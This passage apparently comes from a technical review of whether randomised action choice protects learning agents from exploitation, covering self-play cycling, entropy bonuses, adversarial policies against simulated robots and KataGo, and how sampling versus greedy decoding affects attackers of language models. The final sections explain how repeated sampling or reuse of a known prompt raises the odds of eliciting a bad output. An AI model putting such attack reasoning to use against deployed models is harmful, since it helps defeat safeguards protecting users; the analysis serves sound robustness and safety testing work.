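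Nash-DQN and the methods it beat all learn action values, so the results count against the claim that value-based learning by itself makes an agent exploitable. They don't isolate the effect of acting randomly, because Nash-DQN also differs in the values it learns and the data it learns from.

### Why self-play can go round in circles

When policy-based agents train against copies of themselves, their probabilities may never settle. Take matching pennies again, where the opponent wants the coins to match. Let the agent show heads with probability ½ + a and the opponent with probability ½ + b. If the opponent favours heads, the agent should shift towards tails. If the agent favours heads, the opponent should shift towards heads too. Close to the fair coin, a policy-gradient step of size η does approximately this:

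a ← a − ηb, b ← b + ηa

Squaring and adding the new values gives

new (a² + b²) = (1 + η²) × old (a² + b²)

The two players' policies circle around the fair coin and move further from it with each step. If η is 0.1, a starting distance of 0.1 grows to 0.164 after 100 steps. Each player moves in the direction that would help against the other's current policy, but that policy keeps changing. Greedy agents also cycle, but they jump from one fixed action to the next.

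An entropy bonus with coefficient α adds a pull back towards equal probabilities:

a ← a − η(b + αa), b ← b + η(a − αb)

The square of the distance now changes by a factor of (1 − ηα)² + η² at each step. With α and η both at 0.1, this factor is slightly below 1, and the distance shrinks from 0.1 to 0.061 after 100 steps. The players spiral inwards as long as η is less than 2α/(1 + α²). NFSP also deals with cycling, but does so by averaging over the cycles. The entropy bonus damps the cycles, so the latest policy is itself usable.

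The entropy bonus pulls the policy toward a fair coin, which is the safe policy in matching pennies. In other games this pull introduces an error. In the version of rock-paper-scissors where rock's win counts double, two players with an entropy coefficient of 0.1 would settle at a policy that loses about 0.03 per round to a best response. The loss would be 0.13 with a coefficient of 1, and it is 0.33 with equal probabilities. Too large a bonus therefore makes the agent choose too evenly among its actions, though a bonus that is too small may not stop the cycling.

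### Seven algorithms on five large games

Many researchers had concluded from the cycling problem that ordinary policy-gradient methods were unsuitable for games with hidden information. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that these methods had done badly in earlier experiments only because of poor settings. They started from magnetic mirror descent (MMD), a policy-gradient method that had done well in such games. Each MMD update raises the expected reward, with one penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy and another for moving away from the previous policy. If the reference policy is uniform, the first penalty works much like an entropy bonus. PPO also raises the expected reward, uses an entropy bonus, and limits how far each update moves from the previous policy.

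Rudolph and colleagues compared three general policy-gradient methods (PPO, a variant called PPG, and MMD) with four methods designed for games. These were NFSP and three others:

- PSRO builds up a collection of best responses and mixes between them.
- ESCHER estimates how much the agent regrets not having taken other actions.
- R-NaD is a more specialised policy-gradient method.

The games were Liar's Dice and two versions each of tic-tac-toe and the connection game Hex. In all four versions, players cannot see each other's pieces. For each method and game, 50 settings were tried with three random seeds each, and the best five were run again with ten new seeds each. This came to 7,000 training runs of ten million steps each.

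The three general methods had the lowest exploitability overall and were roughly equal. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse, and ESCHER was never competitive. In the four board games, PSRO's median exploitability across settings was 0.99 or 1, where 1 means that a best response wins every game from either seat. The general methods also matched or beat the others when the agents played each other.

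PPO's exploitability depends heavily on the coefficient of its entropy bonus, even though its policy is stochastic at any value. The best average results came with coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in seven common software libraries are between 0 and 0.01. A researcher who ran PPO with the defaults might well have concluded that it does not work in these games.

The comparison is close to one between value-based and policy-based learning, because NFSP and PSRO both used DQN to learn their best responses. But both also add machinery that might explain their results, and Rudolph and colleagues tested only the original version of each. The policy-gradient methods also had an advantage in tuning, because their search for a good entropy coefficient began at 0.05, a value taken from earlier work on hidden-information games, while the other methods mostly began at the defaults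 of their implementations. Four of the five games are similar, and preliminary tests suggested that all the methods would have kept improving after ten million steps. Rudolph and colleagues say that they have not proved their hypothesis.

Even the better agents could still be exploited. In a separate check, MMD had an estimated exploitability of about 0.20 on one version of Hex after ten million steps, which in a game without draws corresponds to an opponent who wins 60% of the time. A solver that stores every information state separately reached 0.001 on the same game.

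In the other version of Hex, a player who hits a hidden piece may try another cell. On a three-by-three board, the first player doesn't need randomness in this version, because it has a deterministic strategy that always wins. Rudolph and colleagues verified this by playing the strategy against an opponent that chooses uniformly at random. That opponent could make any possible sequence of replies, so a strategy that is certain to beat it beats every opponent. The second player loses whatever it does, so it gains nothing from randomness either. Rudolph and colleagues doubt that such a winning strategy exists on a four-by-four board.

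### PPO and PQN on the same poker games

Reddi and colleagues make the most direct comparison between value-based and policy-based methods. They trained PPO and PQN in self-play on Kuhn and Leduc poker, using ten million samples and ten random seeds. PQN is a form of deep Q-learning designed to run many copies of a game in parallel.

On Kuhn poker, both were clearly less exploitable than a uniformly random player, which has an exploitability of 0.458. This alone does not show that either had learned to randomise well, since a deterministic policy can reach 0.167. Both also tended to oscillate, which Reddi and colleagues attribute to the cycling that is common in self-play. PPO's stochastic policy did not prevent the oscillation. PPO appears to have run without an entropy bonus, judging by the published settings. If so, Rudolph and colleagues' results suggest that it would do badly.

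Reddi and colleagues then used each algorithm as the best-response learner inside NFSP. With NFSP, each was less exploitable in both games than on its own, though neither was optimal on Leduc poker. NFSP also gave both agents the same kind of final policy, a network that imitates the agent's past best responses and assigns a probability to each action. PQN with NFSP therefore ends up with a stochastic policy, even though PQN is value-based.

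The plain versions are harder to compare because Reddi and colleagues do not say whether PQN acted greedily when they measured its exploitability or still took 5% of its actions at random, as it did at the end of training. They also tested the two NFSP versions on six more games, and PPO had the higher average score in three. The opponent in those tests was an earlier PPO agent trained with NFSP, and neither version faced a challenger trained to beat it. Both did poorly at Goofspiel, a bidding game in which players choose their cards at the same time and any fixed sequence of bids is easy to beat.

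## Evidence from strong game programs and language models

In simulated robot contests and in Go, trained challengers have beaten strong agents whose moves were partly random. Language models raise a further problem, because an attacker can often give the same model the same prompt many times.

### Robots that lose to an opponent lying on the ground

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps. They froze each victim robot's network and used PPO to train an opponent against it for 20 million steps. The opponent had no access to the victim's network and could influence what the victim saw only by moving its own body.

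In one contest, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of the games. The newly trained blocker won 86%, although it never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without contact.

Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical one. The runner then won 99% of its games against the same blocker, though it did worse than before against a normal opponent. The runner's weakness therefore lay in how its network responded to the blocker's posture. Unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to exploit this weakness, since opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games.

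The attack was less successful in sumo wrestling, where a robot that falls over loses. The trained opponent learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the opponent won only 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, less often than normal opponents did.

The victims appear to have sampled their actions, since Gleave and colleagues define each victim as a fixed stochastic policy and let the attacker observe actions drawn from it. The attacker learned to win on average despite the randomness.

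Further training protected the runner only against the blocker it had practised against, whose win rate fell to about 10%. A new blocker trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the first one had before that training. Like the first, it lay on the ground, but it won by tripping the runner.

### How KataGo picks its move

KataGo is a very strong open-source Go program that doesn't fit neatly into either the value-based or the policy-based family. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the paper that introduced it, describes a network with a policy head, which gives each move a probability, and a value head, which predicts who will win. KataGo trains the value head on the results of games against itself. It trains the policy head to imitate the moves favoured by a tree search, which looks ahead from the current position, and doesn't use a policy gradient.

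When KataGo plays, the two heads guide a new search. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, give the rule for the final choice, which draws move a with a probability proportional to

N(a)^(1/T)

where N(a) is the number of visits spent on that move and T is a temperature. Suppose that three moves get 400, 80 and 20 visits. At T = 1, KataGo would play them 80%, 16% and 4% of the time. Its default temperature starts at 0.5 and falls towards 0.1 during the game. At 0.1, it would choose the first move over the second by nearly 10 million to one. If two moves get 260 and 240 visits, however, it would still play the second 31% of the time. By default, KataGo also adjusts the counts in favour of the move with the best lower confidence bound, a cautious estimate of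 the move's value.

The search is also random. By default, KataGo turns the board to a random orientation before the network evaluates it, according to its example settings file, *gtp_example.cfg*. Two searches of the same position can therefore give different counts.

As in tic-tac-toe, a perfect Go player wouldn't need this randomness. If an opponent can reliably beat KataGo, it must be because KataGo evaluates some positions incorrectly.

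### Beating KataGo with weak play

Wang and colleagues trained opponents against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run its network on any position but could not read its weights. Their first opponent tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. A hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass stopped this attack completely.

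They then trained a second opponent against KataGo with that rule in place. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The table gives the opponent's results against KataGo without the passing rule.

| KataGo's search per move | Opponent's win rate | Games |
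|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman beyond 128 visits per move. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. KataGo's opponent used 600 visits per move and played Go poorly enough that amateurs could beat it.

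The attack did not depend on predicting KataGo's exact replies. While planning, the opponent assumed that KataGo would play straight from its policy head without searching, but KataGo did search in three of the four rows. A Go expert on the research team learned the attack from the game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Random variation in individual moves does little to stop an attack that works against many different replies.

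### Three attempts to fix it

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training new opponents against each defended program. The table's last column compares the computing power used to train the opponent with that used to train the program it attacked.

| Defended program | Visits per move | Opponent's win rate | Opponent's training compute |
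|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Program with a different network design | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

KataGo's developer made the first defence by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with the dangerous rings. KataGo learned to beat the original attacker, but new opponents found other versions of the ring attack. The opponent in the first row used a different trick, which made KataGo give away two stones for no benefit.

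For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained KataGo and an opponent. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier opponents but still often lost to the latest one. It had also become weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games against the original KataGo when both used 4,096 visits.

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board step by step, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. This program had the same weakness, so the network design was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is. A program that only plays against copies of itself may never learn that its way of judging whether a group is safe fails for ring-shaped groups.

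### Would a different action rule have helped?

None of these experiments compared two action rules on the same victim, so they cannot show whether a fully deterministic version would have lost more often. Giving KataGo more search usually lowered the opponent's win rate, but more search also improves KataGo's evaluation of the position, so this result does not isolate the effect of randomness. The experiments show that an agent can learn a policy, choose some of its moves at random and still be highly exploitable.

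Sampling could help a lot or very little, depending on what the network has learned. Suppose a Go program has ten turns in which to play the one move that would save its ring, but ranks another move higher each time. Under the greedy rule, it never saves the ring. If it plays the saving move with probability 0.05 on each turn, it saves the ring 40% of the time, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40. With a probability of 0.001, it does so only 1% of the time. Raising the temperature would make the saving move more likely, but would also produce more bad moves in ordinary positions.

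An experimenter could test whether choosing moves more randomly makes KataGo easier or harder to attack by changing its temperature setting. They wouldn't need to retrain KataGo, but they would need to train a new opponent for each temperature.

### Repeated attempts against a language model

A language model is a stochastic policy. Its observation is the text so far, and its action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers often train these models further with policy-gradient methods and usually sample their output. They can also use greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token.

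In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent's success is its average score over many rounds, and sampling can reduce that average. Someone who attacks a language model may need only one bad output. If each attempt produces that output with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.001, the numbers are:

| Attempts | Probability of at least one bad output |
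|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 0.632 |
| 3,000 | 0.950 |

Greedy decoding removes this variation, so repeating a prompt gives the attacker no new chances. But if the greedy answer to a prompt is bad, the model gives it every time.

Two hypothetical models could both give bad answers 0.1% of the time overall. One samples its answers and has a 0.1% chance of answering any given prompt badly. The other chooses greedily, so it always answers the same one prompt in 1,000 badly and never fails on the rest.

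| What the attacker does | Success against sampling model | Success against greedy model |
|---|---|---|
| Tries one random prompt once | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Tries one random prompt 1,000 times | 63% | 0.1% |
| Tries 1,000 random prompts once each | 63% | 63% |
| Reuses a prompt that has worked before | 0.1% | 100% |

Greedy decoding therefore helps against an attacker who keeps repeating one prompt, but not against one who varies it. It is worse than sampling once a successful prompt becomes known, because anyone can reuse the prompt and get the same result. Greedy decoding can also make bad answers more common. If the most likely first token has a probability of 0.4 and always leads to a bad answer, while six safe alternatives have a probability of 0.1 each, sampling gives a bad answer 40% of the time and greedy decoding gives one every time.

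*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against making language models deterministic. A safety tester who runs each prompt once with greedy decoding may never see a bad output that appears regularly when thousands of people sample from the same model.

### Training that makes a model nearly deterministic

Sampling changes little if a model puts almost all its probability on one token, and reinforcement learning often makes language models do this to a greater degree. In a common form of this training, the model earns a reward when its answer passes a check, such as whether it solves a maths problem correctly. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how the model can undergo entropy collapse, in which its entropy falls to a very low level as probability gathers on a small set of tokens.

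The paper attributes the collapse mainly to tokens with a positive advantage, meaning they led to a better result than expected. *UloRL* (2025) attributes it more narrowly to continued training on tokens in correct answers that the model already predicts with high probability. In tests on three models, entropy fell during ordinary training but rose when training skipped those tokens. This fits the general tendency of policy-based methods to keep raising the preference for a rewarded action that is already the most likely.

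Cui and colleagues found that an entropy bonus with a fixed coefficient was not enough to prevent entropy collapse, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports a finding by Luo and colleagues that sampling at a higher temperature only delays the collapse. This research is mainly concerned with learning. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) warns that a model rewarded only for accuracy explores less and may stop improving.

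The effect for an attacker depends on the length of the answer. The table assumes that the model chooses between two tokens at each step, always with the same probabilities.

| Probability of the top token | Entropy per token | Chance that sampling picks the top token 100 times in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 0.008 | 90% |

A model that picks its top token 99% of the time will still usually depart from the greedy choice at least once in 100 tokens. Rare outputs also remain possible when entropy is low. In the last row, the other token has a probability of 0.001 at each step, so an attacker who needs it at one particular step has a 63% chance of getting it at least once in 1,000 attempts.

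### Why greedy decoding can still vary

On real servers, the same prompt can produce different answers even with greedy decoding, because of rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding a second 0.004 still gives 1.00. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01.

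Servers process several users' requests together in a batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that fast software chooses the order of addition based on the shape of the calculation, which depends on the batch. A different order can change the result slightly through rounding. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other requests arrive at the same time.

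*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, answered the same prompt alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and in a batch of 128 mixed prompts. Four of the five answers were identical, but the one from the batch of 8 differed from the 58th token onwards. With only one prompt, the experiment shows that the answer can change with the batch but not how often this happens.

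*MarginGate* (2026) found that rounding errors rarely changed the chosen token, and that the changes occurred where the top two tokens were nearly tied. These errors act like a very small attack on the network's outputs. They offer little protection against a deliberate attack, because a bad token with a clear lead will still rank first on every server.

The number format also affects how much accuracy varies under greedy decoding. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared three formats across 12 combinations of graphics card, number of cards and batch size. Accuracy varied substantially with BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. It varied moderately with FP16, which is slightly more precise, and hardly at all with the 32-bit format FP32.

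Greater precision takes more computation, so some researchers apply it only to close decisions. *MarginGate* rechecks a token when its lead over the second choice is small. On the model Llama-3.1-8B, it made greedy outputs reproducible by rechecking 18.56% of the steps. Du, Khan and colleagues (*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, 2026) tried to make BF16 and FP16 give the same answers by recomputing only the network's last layer in FP32 when the lead was small. This raised the share of identical answers by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of graphics card, but the benefit disappeared with batches of eight or more, because most of the error then came from earlier layers.
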